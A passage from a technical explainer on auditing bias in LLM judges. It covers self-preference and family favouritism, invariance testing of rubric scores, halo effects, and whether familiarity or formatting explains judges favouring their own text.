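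Adding judges dilutes favouritism but doesn't make it random. If one judge on a panel of five adds 0.5 points to its own family's responses, the panel's average still gives that family a 0.1-point advantage over a source with no relative on the panel. Scoring more responses doesn't reduce this advantage. *CyclicJudge* (2026) proposes rotating the judges, which cancels each judge's average severity. Its statistical model leaves interactions in the error term, and rotation reduces them only at the same rate as ordinary noise.

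### Adding a term for self-preference

A mixed-effects model can combine variance components with a term for favour. Chae and colleagues fitted one to a task in which style could play no part. Ten models each chose 20 items from a list of 200 one-sentence story elements, such as events and characters, and repeated this 30 times. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, without knowing who had made them. The equation was

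    score = constant + β × self + judge + source + selection + error

The judge term is severity, the source term is the quality of a model's selections, and "self" is 1 when a judge scores its own selection. Before adjusting for severity and quality, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than others', and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 points higher. But most other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. Two judges scored their own selections lower than others', including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which scored its own 0.90 points lower.

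After the adjustments, the average self-preference was 0.18 points, but it fell to 0.003 when Chae and colleagues left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. On each criterion, these two judges gave one of two neighbouring marks in at least 81% of their ratings. They could create an apparent self-preference even though they scored their own selections almost the same as others' (+0.04 and −0.08 points).

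One possible explanation is that some judges are less sensitive to quality than others. If the other judges rated Llama's and Mistral's selections well below average, the equation predicts that Llama and Mistral will do the same. A judge that gives nearly everything the same mark will then score its own selections above the prediction, and the equation counts the difference as self-preference.

An average near zero can also hide large effects in individual judges. When Chae and colleagues let self-preference vary by judge, the average was not significant, but the standard deviation between judges was 0.41 to 0.63 points. If the effects are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, about a third of judges score their own text at least half a point too high or too low. Some of this spread could again come from unequal sensitivity.

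### Four families that judge each other

Awuni and colleagues designed their study to isolate family preference. They used models from four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied models of two sizes, and no judge assessed its own output. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from every family compared every pair of families' answers in both orders:

    194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312 judgments

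A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the two orders are averaged. P(j, s) is the average support that judge *j* gives to source *s*. A judge's average over the four sources is always 0.5, because it can't favour both answers in a comparison. The additive equation therefore loses its leniency term and becomes

    P(j, s) = 0.5 + Q(s) + G(j, s)

The source's strength Q(s) and the interaction G(j, s) are again deviations from an average, so the Q values sum to zero across sources, and the G values sum to zero across sources for each judge and across judges for each source.

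It seems natural to look at one judge and compare its support for its own family *f* with its average support for the other three. Since the Q and G terms for the other three add up to minus those for *f*, the result is

    P(f, f) − average of P(f, other sources)
      = [Q(f) + G(f, f)] + [Q(f) + G(f, f)] / 3
      = (4/3) × [Q(f) + G(f, f)]

This mixes the interaction with the strength of the family. The alternative is to look at one source and compare its own family's judge with the other three judges. Q(f) is then the same on both sides and cancels:

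    P(f, f) − average of P(other judges, f)
      = [Q(f) + G(f, f)] − [Q(f) − G(f, f) / 3]
      = (4/3) × G(f, f)

Awuni and colleagues call the second result the family's lift. The table shows both comparisons. The lifts and support figures come from their study, and the middle column is calculated from the first formula.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Comparing sources within one judge | Comparing judges on one source (lift) |
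|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 points | +7.6 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +5.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +5.7 points | +8.4 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 points | +7.6 points |

The Qwen and Yi families have the same lift, although the Qwen judge looks very biased and the Yi judge looks fair when each is assessed only on its own verdicts. Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. Across the four families, the comparison within one judge has a correlation of .95 with a Bradley–Terry score, which estimates strength from wins and losses. The lift has a correlation of −.24 with the same score, although four families are too few to distinguish this from zero.

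The overall lift is 6.7 points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4. Awuni and colleagues analysed the data in 72 ways, varying the prompts, the size of the judges and the treatment of ties, and the lift ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. It was 6.6 points when they repeated part of the study with the smaller judges at full numerical precision. The result depends most on the Qwen judge, and the overall lift falls to 3.7 points without it.

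### How large is the bonus behind the lift?

A lift of 6.7 points doesn't mean that judges add 6.7 points to their own family's chance of winning. Suppose every judge adds the same bonus *b* to its own family's support in each comparison, and that the judges otherwise agree. Family *f* then gains *b* from its own judge. But each of the other judges also favours its own family against *f*, which happens in one of *f*'s three comparisons and costs it *b*/3 on average. The lift subtracts this loss:

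    lift = b − (−b/3) = 4b/3

A lift of 6.7 points therefore corresponds to a bonus of about 5 points.

If the bonuses differ, each family's lift is its own judge's bonus plus one ninth of the sum of the other three. Solving for the bonuses from the published lifts gives about 6.9 points for the Gemma judge, 6.0 each for the Qwen and Yi judges, and only 1.3 for the Llama judge. Even if the Llama judge had no bonus, the other judges' favouritism would give Llama a lift of about 2.1 points, well within the 95% interval for its lift (0.7 to 6.0). Under these assumptions, the positive lifts are good evidence of favouritism by the Gemma, Qwen and Yi judges, but not by the Llama judge.

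A bonus of this size has little effect on a measure of reliability. In a smaller experiment, Anand had four judges compare 11 systems with a fixed opponent. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points of win rate between systems but only 3.3 points for the judge-by-source interaction, so the reliability limit for one judge was 0.986. But if four judges each added 5 points to their own family's support, the interaction in a study like that of Awuni and colleagues would have a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. An interaction as small as the one Anand found could therefore contain considerable favouritism.

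Favour matters most when the competing systems are close. Awuni and colleagues compare their lift with the gaps between neighbours in the top ten of the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. The median gap was 1.09 points, and eight of the nine gaps were smaller than 6.7. They caution that the lift and the leaderboard's win rate are different quantities.

### Quality controls and a human check

Awuni and colleagues also tested whether differences in quality could explain the effect. In a regression with no other variables, sharing a family with the judge multiplied an answer's odds of support by 1.31. After they added controls for the families' strength, answer length, similarity in style and several other variables, the factor was 1.35.

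As an independent check, three researchers compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing their sources. One researcher was excluded under criteria set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs (kappa = .482). On the 248 of these pairs with complete judge data, the family coefficient was 0.370 log-odds without the human verdict and 0.382 with it.

This stability reveals little about whether the judges are biased. All four judges assessed the same answers, so comparing a judge's scores for its own family's answers with other judges' scores for those answers already holds quality constant. Controlling for quality again should change little in either case.

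A more serious alternative is that the judges apply different standards. Suppose Gemma's answers are warmer than the others and the Gemma judge gives warmth more weight than other judges do. If warmth is a legitimate part of helpfulness, some of the lift comes from a disagreement about what counts as helpful. A single human verdict on which answer is better doesn't settle this.

The controls also do not rule out surface features, because the style measure captures broad similarity in meaning and style but not specific habits such as headings, lists or hedging. Awuni and colleagues also examined one possible cause, how predictable each answer was to the judge.

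### Answer order and the choice of panel

In 55.4% of pairs, the judge named a different winner when the answers changed places. The rate was 42.1% for the Qwen judge, 47.3% for Llama, 53.4% for Yi and 78.8% for Gemma. Random indecision alone can't produce rates above 50%. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability *p* each time, independently of the order, the verdict flips with probability

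    2 × p × (1 − p)

which is at most 0.5. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability *q* will instead flip in q² + (1 − q)² of pairs. Gemma's rate corresponds to a *q* of about 0.88. Anand found a preference for the first answer too, in a different set of judges, where systems won 8.6 percentage points more often in first place than in second.

Averaging the two orders turns a flipped pair into a draw. This prevents a preference for the first answer from looking like favouritism, but it also removes any real favouritism in that pair. When Awuni and colleagues kept only the pairs with a consistent winner, the lift rose to 21.1 points. They don't treat this as a corrected estimate, because the remaining pairs are a selected group with many more of Qwen's verdicts than Gemma's.

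Replacing a panel of one judge from each family with a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates changed 18.5% of outcomes. Using only the Qwen judge changed 22.1%, and using only the Gemma judge changed 58.3%. Much of Gemma's figure probably comes from its preference for the first answer, since so many of its pairs ended as draws. The 18.5% may also reflect other differences between the judges, so it can't be attributed to family preference alone.

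### What is left after severity

An auditor can also fit a rater model without a DRF term and examine the residuals, which are the differences between actual and predicted scores. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, used residuals to find out whether people and LLM judges have trouble with the same texts. They fitted one many-facet Rasch model to eight human raters and another to 17 open-weight LLM judges. Both groups had scored 1,600 news summaries on coherence, consistency with the source article, fluency and relevance.

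For each summary and criterion, Cong and colleagues averaged the size of the raters' residuals. A high average means that the scores remained erratic after the model accounted for quality, severity and the difficulty of the criterion. Human and LLM estimates of quality correlated at .372, but the two groups' average residuals correlated at only .145. Consistency was harder for the LLM judges to score, and coherence was harder for humans. On consistency, 74.7% of summaries were above the LLM judges' median residual, compared with 50.8% for humans.

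The contrast remained when Cong and colleagues compared only the expert humans with the LLM judges of at least 7 billion parameters, with rank correlations of .688 for quality and .092 for the residuals. Noise in averages over a few raters lowers such correlations. The two groups may therefore share more difficulties than these figures suggest.

Favouritism would also appear in these residuals, but an average of their sizes can't reveal it, because a score that is half a point too high counts the same as one that is half a point too low. An auditor can look for favouritism by keeping the signs and averaging the residuals separately for each judge and source. If a judge's scores for its own family are consistently above the rater model's predictions, that average will be positive.

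## Does a rubric measure the same thing in texts from different sources?

A judge may favour a source on some criteria and treat it fairly on others. A test of measurement invariance checks for this by examining whether texts of equal quality have the same expected scores on each criterion, whatever their source. Unlike most DIF analyses of a judge, it needs no outside reference score, because it estimates quality from what the criteria have in common. An auditor can run it on existing rubric scores, but it won't detect a bonus that the judge adds equally to every criterion.

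### The factor model

Most invariance tests use a factor model, which treats each criterion as a separate and imperfect measurement of the same underlying quality. For response *i* and criterion *c*,

    score(i, c) = ν_c + λ_c × η_i + error

- **η_i** is the latent quality of the response.
- **ν_c** is the intercept, or the expected score on criterion *c* when quality is 0.
- **λ_c** is the loading, or how many points the score rises for each unit of quality.
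- **The error** is everything that affects this criterion's score but not the others.

Latent quality has no natural unit, so analysts usually set its average to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 in one of the groups. If clarity has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.8, a response one unit above that group's average quality has an expected clarity score of 3.8.

To compare sources, an auditor gives each source its own intercepts, loadings and error variances, then checks which parameters could be equal across sources. An intercept that differs between sources corresponds to uniform DIF, and a loading that differs corresponds to non-uniform DIF.

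### The four levels of invariance

Analysts test invariance in steps, and each step keeps the requirements of the one before it. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper on questionnaires that LLMs fill in, describes the same sequence.

| Level | What must be equal across sources | What an auditor can then compare | How a judge could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
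| Configural | Which criteria belong to which factor | Only the general structure of the scores | It separates accuracy from style in other models' texts, but not in its own family's |
| Metric | Loadings | Differences in quality within each source | Its clarity scores hardly fall when its own family's texts get worse |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Average quality between sources | It gives its own family 0.4 extra points for clarity at equal quality |
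| Strict | Error variances | Also how precisely each criterion measures quality | Its scores are more erratic for an unfamiliar style |

Comparing average scores between sources requires scalar invariance. With only metric invariance, scoring two sources is like using two thermometers, one in degrees Celsius and one in kelvins. Both show the same change in temperature from yesterday to today, but you can't compare their readings directly unless you know how far apart their zero points are.

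The process can also stop before the first comparison. In the 2023 paper, no model of human personality fitted the LLMs' answers acceptably, so there was no common structure to compare between groups. A similar problem could arise with a rubric if a judge's scores don't follow the structure the rubric's designers intended.

### Testing for a bonus on one criterion

The standard tool is a multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. The auditor fits the model with separate parameters for each source, then makes the loadings equal, then the intercepts, and checks at each step how much worse the model reproduces the data. The chi-squared statistic (χ²) measures the mismatch, and a significant increase counts against invariance. In large samples, even trivial differences are significant, so researchers also use the comparative fit index (CFI):

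    CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) for the model / (χ² − df) for a baseline

Here df is the number of degrees of freedom, and the baseline is a model in which the criteria are unrelated. Under a common rule from Cheung and Rensvold (2002), a step fails if CFI drops by more than .01 from the previous step. Many researchers add a limit of .015 on the increase in RMSEA, a measure of misfit per degree of freedom. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) applied both limits to a student questionnaire. When it compared students by gender, family background and field of study, CFI never changed by more than .002 and RMSEA fell at every step. It concluded that researchers could compare the groups' averages.

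In this invented example, a judge scores 500 responses from its own family and 500 from other sources on a scale from 0 to 5. The two sets are equally good, but the judge adds 0.4 points to its own family's clarity scores.

| Criterion | Own family | Others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.60 | 3.60 | 0 |
| Completeness | 3.40 | 3.40 | 0 |
| Relevance | 3.90 | 3.90 | 0 |
| Clarity | 4.10 | 3.70 | 0.40 |
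| Mean | 3.75 | 3.65 | 0.10 |

Suppose the loadings are equal, each criterion has a standard deviation of 1, and every pair of criteria correlates at .64. The configural and metric models then fit well. But if the auditor makes the intercepts equal, the model can only fit the higher clarity scores by giving the family higher quality. The best fit gives the family an advantage of about 0.1 points on every criterion, which is 0.3 too little for clarity and 0.1 too much for the other three.

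This misfit adds about 80 to χ², far above the significance threshold of about 8 for this step. The baseline model's χ² exceeds its degrees of freedom by about 2,000, so CFI falls from 1 to 1 − 80/2,000 = 0.96, a drop four times the limit.

If the bonus were 0.2 points, the misfit would be a quarter as large, and CFI would fall by .01, just within the limit. Collecting more responses wouldn't change this, because the misfit and the baseline grow in proportion. An auditor who relies on CFI alone could therefore accept a bonus of up to 0.2 points on one of four criteria. The χ² test would still detect a 0.2-point bonus in this sample, and so would the RMSEA limit, because the model has no other misfit.

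### Partial invariance and its limits

When scalar invariance fails, the auditor can look for the criterion responsible and let its intercept differ between sources. This is called partial invariance. In the example, freeing the clarity intercept restores the fit. The model then estimates equal quality for both sources and an extra 0.4 points on clarity for the family's texts. The auditor can still compare the sources' quality because the other three criteria have the same intercepts for both.

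Like purification in a DIF analysis, this depends on the judge being fair on most criteria. Otherwise, the auditor will free the intercepts of the fair criteria and treat the biased ones as fair.

If the judge added 0.4 points to all four criteria, a measurement model with equal intercepts would fit perfectly. It would count the whole bonus as better writing, and the scores would pass every invariance test. To detect the bonus, the auditor has to include an outside score, such as a human rating, as a fifth measurement. They also have to decide in advance to trust it, because a search for the worst-fitting measurement would flag the human rating rather than the four inflated criteria.

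No published study appears to have tested a judge's scores for measurement invariance across text sources. The closest work compares people with LLMs that answer questionnaires. For example, *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) used multi-group factor analysis to compare real respondents with respondents simulated by an LLM. Judges' scores would suit this analysis if the rubric had at least four criteria and each source supplied several hundred responses. With only three, a one-factor model for a single source reproduces the correlations exactly, so the auditor can't check whether the structure is right.

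### Would a tenth of a point change a ranking?

The bonus for clarity raises the family's mean score by only 0.1 points, but many differences that researchers report are not much larger. Anand collected 60 published improvements on benchmarks with LLM judges and converted them to a scale with a range of five points. The median improvement was 0.28 points, and a quarter of the improvements were 0.13 or less. Among the 17 improvements on MT-Bench, the median was 0.17.

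A bonus of 0.1 points reverses the true order of two systems only if the favoured system is worse by less than 0.1 points. Random error can easily hide an effect this small. Anand estimates that with 30 MT-Bench questions and one judge, two systems must differ by 0.63 points for the difference to be significant, which implies a standard error of 0.63 / 1.96 = 0.32. With that error, the bonus raises the favoured system's chance of coming first from 50% to about 62% when the two systems are equally good.

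The bonus matters more as the evaluation becomes more precise. If the standard error were 0.05, the favoured system would come first about 98% of the time, and the difference would often be statistically significant. An evaluator who added questions to separate two systems with similar scores would become more confident in a ranking that depends on the judge's preference for a particular kind of clarity.

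### How halo can look like quality

The factor in a factor model is whatever the criteria share, which may not be quality. It may instead be halo, where a rater's overall impression influences the scores on separate criteria. For example, a judge that favors a response's style may also give it higher marks for accuracy and completeness.

Suppose that 30% of the variance in each criterion's scores comes from quality, 40% from an overall impression unrelated to quality, and 30% from influences specific to the criterion. Any two criteria then correlate at .70, and a one-factor model fits perfectly. But quality accounts for only 0.30 / 0.70 = 43% of the variance in that factor. If the judge forms a better impression of its own family's texts than of other texts of equal quality, it raises their scores on all the criteria together, and an invariance test misses this evenly spread bonus.

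In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) examined Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge to compare models. They found factor correlations above .93 between most of the judge's criteria, which they call factor collapse. When correlations are that high, the separate scores add little information to a single overall score.

A judge's scores on different criteria can correlate highly without a halo effect, because good responses are often good in several ways. In *Deterministic vs. Probabilistic Summarisation* (2026), a Llama 3 judge ranked summaries of computer code on five criteria. Its rankings for accuracy, adequacy and two other aspects of content correlated with its overall ranking at .88 to .92, but its ranking for conciseness correlated at only .40. An accurate summary is probably more adequate too, but there is less reason to expect it to be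 shorter. The lower correlation for conciseness also shows that this judge didn't simply apply one overall impression to all five criteria.

Feuer and colleagues also measured how well a judge's criterion scores explain its overall verdict, which they call schematic adherence. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes the calculation, which fits one regression with the criterion scores alone and another that adds their squares and products, then takes the higher R², the share of variance explained. In the earlier results it cites, R² ranged from .10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to .74 for GPT-4o-mini. The paper attributes the unexplained variance to influences outside the rubric. These could include a preference for style, but random variation in the verdicts would also lower R².

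### The essay audit's conflicting results on halo

In the audit of essay judges, Sunkavalli tried to separate halo from real quality by first using a many-facet Rasch model to remove the effects of essay quality, judge severity and criterion difficulty. Sunkavalli then counted correlations between a judge's residuals on different criteria as halo. On the Portuguese essays, the average correlation was .264, and individual judges ranged from .15 to .49.

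For comparison, Sunkavalli calculated the same statistic for trained people who had scored English essays. It was .00 to .07 on one set of essays and .26 on another, with a pooled value of .148. The pre-registered test was whether the judges exceeded the human value by more than .10, and they passed that threshold by .016. But the judges and the humans had scored different essays, in different languages, with different rubrics.

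Sunkavalli therefore had 11 judges score the English essays on the same traits as the humans, and fitted one model to everyone's scores for each set. The direction reversed:

| English essays | Judges' range | Judges' median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .07–.36 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
| Set 8 | .27–.58 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

On both sets, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because they ran the second comparison only after seeing the first result.

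The human raters' values also changed, from .00–.26 when the model included only humans to .36–.59 when it included the judges. This is likely because the model estimates essay quality from all the scores, so an impression that most raters share becomes part of the estimate and disappears from the residuals. With 11 judges and two humans, the estimate mostly reflects what the judges share, so the second comparison may understate the judges' halo and overstate the humans'.

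When six of the cheaper judges scored each criterion in a separate call, their median halo fell from .31 to .16, with a drop in five of the six. This should make an invariance test more informative, since a bonus for one criterion is less likely to spread to the others. Separate scoring doesn't remove favouritism, though. In the main experiments by Pombal, Rei and Martins, judges also saw one criterion at a time, and several still favoured their own responses.

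### Does the rubric transfer from human raters to LLMs?

An auditor can also group scores by rater instead of by source, to test whether a rubric means the same thing when a person and an LLM apply it. This is a separate question from favouritism, because a judge may interpret "clarity" differently from people but apply that interpretation equally to all sources. A judge may also match human scores on average while favouring one source and marking down another.

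Sachdeva and Boudol tested whether nine LLMs and thousands of people put the same hate speech questions on the same scale. They estimated one scale from human ratings and another from LLM ratings alone. The comments fell in nearly the same order on both scales, with a rank correlation of .916.

Questions about respect, attacks and insults had similar spacing on both scales. But those about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further up the LLM scale, and the general question of whether a comment is hate speech was lower, in line with the analysis anchored to human ratings. Sachdeva and Boudol aligned the scales at the question about sentiment, but aligning them at a different question would have shifted all the questions equally and kept the wider spacing.

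In the factor model, these are differences in intercepts. The Rasch model assumes that every question is equally sensitive to hatefulness, so this comparison doesn't test whether loadings differ. The comments can stay in the same order despite these differences because each comment's score combines all ten questions. A system that acted on the violence question alone would be more affected by the change.

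Sachdeva and Boudol also checked whether the answer options worked as an ordered scale. "Strongly agree" should require a more hateful comment than "agree". If these thresholds are out of order, at least one option is never the most likely answer at any level of hatefulness. The LLMs' thresholds for dehumanisation, violence and genocide had no consistent order. The models agreed closely with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was .758 for violence), but this didn't show that the five options represented five distinct levels.

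The problem may come partly from the questions rather than the LLMs. The researchers had already reduced the same three questions to two options each in the human data to make the scale work better.

LLMs can also differ considerably from each other. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven LLMs from different providers score companies' earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and uncertainty. The average rank correlation between models was .52, and differences between calls that were common to all the models' scores made up 34% of the variation. Financial analysts did not disagree more where the models did, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from the models and not from ambiguous statements. In further statistical analyses using the scores, the choice of model could change the sign of an effect.

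### Changing the wording of the prompt

A rubric may also change its meaning when only the prompt changes. Choi and colleagues tested this with a graded response model, which is designed for ordered marks. For prompt version *p*, the probability that a judge gives a response at least the mark *k* is

    P(mark ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_p × (θ − b_pk)))

θ is the response's quality as estimated from that judge's marks. The discrimination a_p is how sharply the marks respond to quality, much like a loading. The threshold b_pk is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving at least the mark *k*, and it plays the role of an intercept. Each prompt version has its own discrimination and thresholds, but θ is the same for all of them. The four versions were the original prompt, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms.

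Choi and colleagues calculated how much estimated quality varied among responses with the same mark, and how much this variation changed between versions. They accepted a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of up to 0.10 and required the quality estimates to have a reliability of at least 0.70. An invariance analysis would instead have made the parameters equal and tested the fit.

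None of the seven judges met both limits on every criterion. On the fluency of news summaries, GPT-4o's coefficient of variation was 0.06 and GPT-4o-mini's was 0.60. When judges scored images, reliability was high (.80 to .96), but the coefficients of variation ranged from 0.16 to 1.32. High reliability therefore did not mean that marks kept the same meaning when the wording changed.

Choi and colleagues then compared the judges' quality estimates with human scores. For the coherence of summaries, the estimates rose steadily with the human scores. The researchers conclude that in text tasks, LLMs and people measure the same construct on different scales. The correlations with human scores were only about .2 to .5, which weakens this conclusion because the judges could also be responding to other features. For the visual quality of edited images, some estimates levelled off or fell as human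 scores rose, so the judges may have been measuring something else.

### Similar loadings may mean little

Researchers sometimes compare factors with Tucker's congruence coefficient, which measures the similarity of two sets of loadings, *a* and *b*:

    φ = Σ(a × b) / √(Σa² × Σb²)

Researchers often take a value of .95 or more for Tucker's congruence coefficient (φ) as evidence of the same factor, and .85 to .94 as fair similarity. But φ is high whenever all the loadings are positive and of similar size. For example, if four criteria have loadings of .8, .7, .6 and .5 for one source and .5, .6, .7 and .8 for another, the order is reversed, but φ is still 1.64 / 1.74 = .94.

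Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, found this problem with LLMs that answered questionnaires in the role of human respondents. They compared the LLMs' factors with those of real employees on a 17-item work engagement questionnaire. They also calculated φ after shuffling the items to find out which values could arise by chance. For 10 of 37 models, the real value was within the range for shuffled items, so the usual thresholds were not a reliable guide.

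These models were answering surveys, not judging texts, but halo would create the same conditions in a judge's scores by making all the loadings high and similar. An auditor can use the same shuffling test to compare a judge's loadings for two sources if the rubric has enough criteria. Four criteria have only 24 possible orders, so even the best match would arise by chance 1 time in 24, or about 4%.

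## Which shared features account for the effect?

A judge-by-source interaction shows that a judge favours a source, but not what the judge responds to. It could be headings, length, familiar phrasing or a clue about who wrote the text. An auditor can look for the cause in three ways:

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Add the feature to the statistical model and see whether the source effect shrinks | Whether the favoured texts have more of the feature and the scores follow it | Whether the score would change if only the feature changed |
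| Edit the feature and keep the content the same | Whether the edit changes the score | Whether the edit also changed something else that matters |
| Change only the stated author | Whether the author's name changes the score | How the judge responds to the text itself |

Adding a feature to the statistical model takes the least work of these methods because it needs no new judgments. Researchers have used it mostly to test whether judges favour text that is easy for them to predict.

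### Perplexity and the familiarity hypothesis

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, it gives every possible next token a probability. It can do this for a text that someone else wrote, which shows how predictable that text is to the model. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

    mean log-likelihood = (ln p₁ + ... + ln p_N) / N
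    perplexity = e^(−mean log-likelihood)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.625. Their logarithms are −0.22, −0.69, −1.39 and −0.47, so the mean log-likelihood is −0.69 and the perplexity is e^0.69 = 2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step, and familiar text has a low perplexity because the model is less uncertain about each token.

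In 2024, *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested whether familiarity explains self-preference, using pairs of chatbot responses that people had compared. When people preferred GPT-4's response to another model's, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other response, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This 52-percentage-point gap was the largest among the eight judges tested. Some of it may come from errors in the human verdicts. People chose GPT-4's response in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, so a fair number of the other 278 verdicts could be mistakes or near ties.

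The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they tested the hypothesis on the other six judges, all small open models. They grouped pairs of responses by their difference in perplexity and calculated how often the judge and the humans chose each response. Four of the six judges favoured the more predictable (lower-perplexity) response more strongly than people did. For four judges, their own responses and other models' responses won about equally often at the same difference in perplexity.

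The paper concludes that self-preference is essentially a preference for familiar text, but familiarity can't be the only influence. One of the judges, Oasst-Pythia-12B, favoured predictable text more strongly than people did and still underrated its own responses. The paper did not test this explanation on the judge with the strongest self-preference.

### Predictability in the four-family study

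Awuni and colleagues tested whether familiarity could also explain family preference. They calculated each judge's mean log-likelihood for the first 400 characters of every response. The average was −0.69 for responses from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others, equivalent to perplexities of 2 and 4.

They then added the judge's likelihood advantage to their regression, which is its mean log-likelihood for one response minus that for the competing response. The coefficient for sharing a family fell from 0.299 to 0.116, or by 61%. Sharing a family multiplied a response's odds of support by 1.35 before this change and by 1.12 after it. The remaining effect was significant (p = 0.006). Each standard deviation of likelihood advantage multiplied the odds by about 1.15.

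A different measure of similarity, based on an embedding model, was not a significant predictor (p = 0.91). An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meaning and style get similar lists. Answers to the same prompt have much the same content, so this measure may have varied too little to be useful.

### Why a smaller coefficient doesn't prove a cause

Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity causes 61% of family preference, partly because another feature could both make a text more predictable and lead the judge to favor it.

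Suppose a judge gives one extra point for headings and ignores predictability. Its own family uses headings in 80% of responses and other sources in 20%, so the family has an advantage of 0.60 points. Suppose also that 90% of responses with headings are predictable to the judge, but only 10% of those without. Among predictable responses, 97% of the family's have headings, compared with 69% of the others'. Among unpredictable responses, the shares are 31% and 3%. The family's advantage within each group is therefore 0.28 points. Adding predictability to the statistical model removes 53% of the source effect, even though the judge ignores predictability.

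Predictability may also correlate with real quality. A clear sentence is easier to predict than a confused one, so a judge that rewards clarity will tend to give predictable text higher scores.

The 61% figure is hard to interpret because coefficients in a logistic regression can change when an auditor adds a variable unrelated to the source. Suppose sharing a family raises the pass rate from 50% to 75% on easy prompts and from 10% to 25% on hard ones. The odds ratio is 3 in both cases. If half the prompts are easy for both sources, the overall pass rates are 30% and 50%, which gives an odds ratio of 2.33. Adding prompt difficulty to the model would raise the coefficient from 0.85 to 1.10, even though both sources answered the same prompts. This kind of change raises coefficients, so it doesn't explain the fall that Awuni and colleagues found, but it means that the 61% can't be read as the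 share of the effect that the added variables explain.

### Self-preference at similar perplexity

Pombal and colleagues compared texts with similar perplexity instead of adding perplexity to a regression. For each of nine open-weight judges, they sorted the responses of all 12 models into four equal groups by perplexity. Within each group, they then recalculated their self-preference ratio, which is based on false passes.

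If familiarity explained everything, the ratio would always be about 1. In the group with the lowest perplexity, it was 1.48 for programming problems (LiveCodeBench) and 1.03 for medical conversations (HealthBench), both significantly above 1. For simple instructions that a program can check (IFEval), it was 0.94, which did not differ significantly from 1. The judges' own responses rarely had high perplexity, so the other groups provide little evidence. In one of them, the ratio was 17.6, with an interval from 0 to 44.

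These results suggest that familiarity doesn't fully explain the effect, at least for code. But a group containing a quarter of all responses covers a wide range of perplexity, so a judge's own responses may still be more predictable than the others in it. Such a difference could explain a ratio as small as 1.03. Shared misunderstandings of a problem could also produce the result for code, and finer matching on perplexity wouldn't remove their influence.

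### Length and format

Judges often give longer answers higher scores, but length doesn't seem to explain the main results. Controlling for length made little difference to the estimates in Awuni et al. or Spiliopoulou et al.

Length may still affect how strong self-preference is. Pombal and colleagues divided each judge's own responses into four groups by length and calculated the average ratio for each:

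| Benchmark | Shortest | Second | Third | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 0.90 | 3.12 | 2.66 | 5.32 |
| HealthBench | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| IFEval | 1.07 | 1.22 | 1.17 | 1.02 |

The ratio rose with length for code and medical advice but not for simple instructions. Pombal and colleagues suggest that longer responses are harder to evaluate. Harder programming problems also tend to need longer programs, so the pattern for code doesn't show that the judges reward length itself.

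Format is harder to study with existing scores because models use headings and lists where those suit the content. An auditor has to edit the text to separate the effect of format from that of content.

### Editing the text

Suppose a judge scores its own answers and another model's, each with and without headings. The table shows invented average scores.

| Source | With headings | Without headings |
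|---|---|---|
| The judge | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| The other model | 7.7 | 7.2 |

If the judge normally writes headings and the other model doesn't, the original gap between their scores is 8.0 − 7.2 = 0.8 points. When both use the same format, the gap is 0.3 points, so headings account for 0.5 points. The remaining 0.3 could come from better content or from other features.

An unrelated judge should score the same edited texts. If it also lowers the score by 0.5 points when the headings are removed, either both judges reward headings or removing them made the answers harder to read. If it lowers the score by only 0.1 points, the other 0.4 is specific to the first judge. Researchers also need to check that each edit is construct-preserving, Chen and colleagues' term for an edit that leaves the correct verdict unchanged.

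Paraphrasing changes many surface features at once. An auditor can have a third model reword both sources' answers and see whether the judge still gives its own answers extra credit. But the paraphrasing model adds its own style, and if it belongs to the judge's family, it will make every answer more familiar to the judge. It may also leave out details or correct mistakes.

Authorship obfuscation is a more targeted version that changes just enough of a text to stop the judge from identifying it as its own. After either kind of edit, the auditor should measure perplexity again and ask the judge which texts it wrote, to check that the edit worked. If the judge can no longer tell but still favours its own answers, the cause is probably their substance. If it no longer favours them, it was responding to something in the wording, but the experiment doesn't show which part.

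### Recognising its own text

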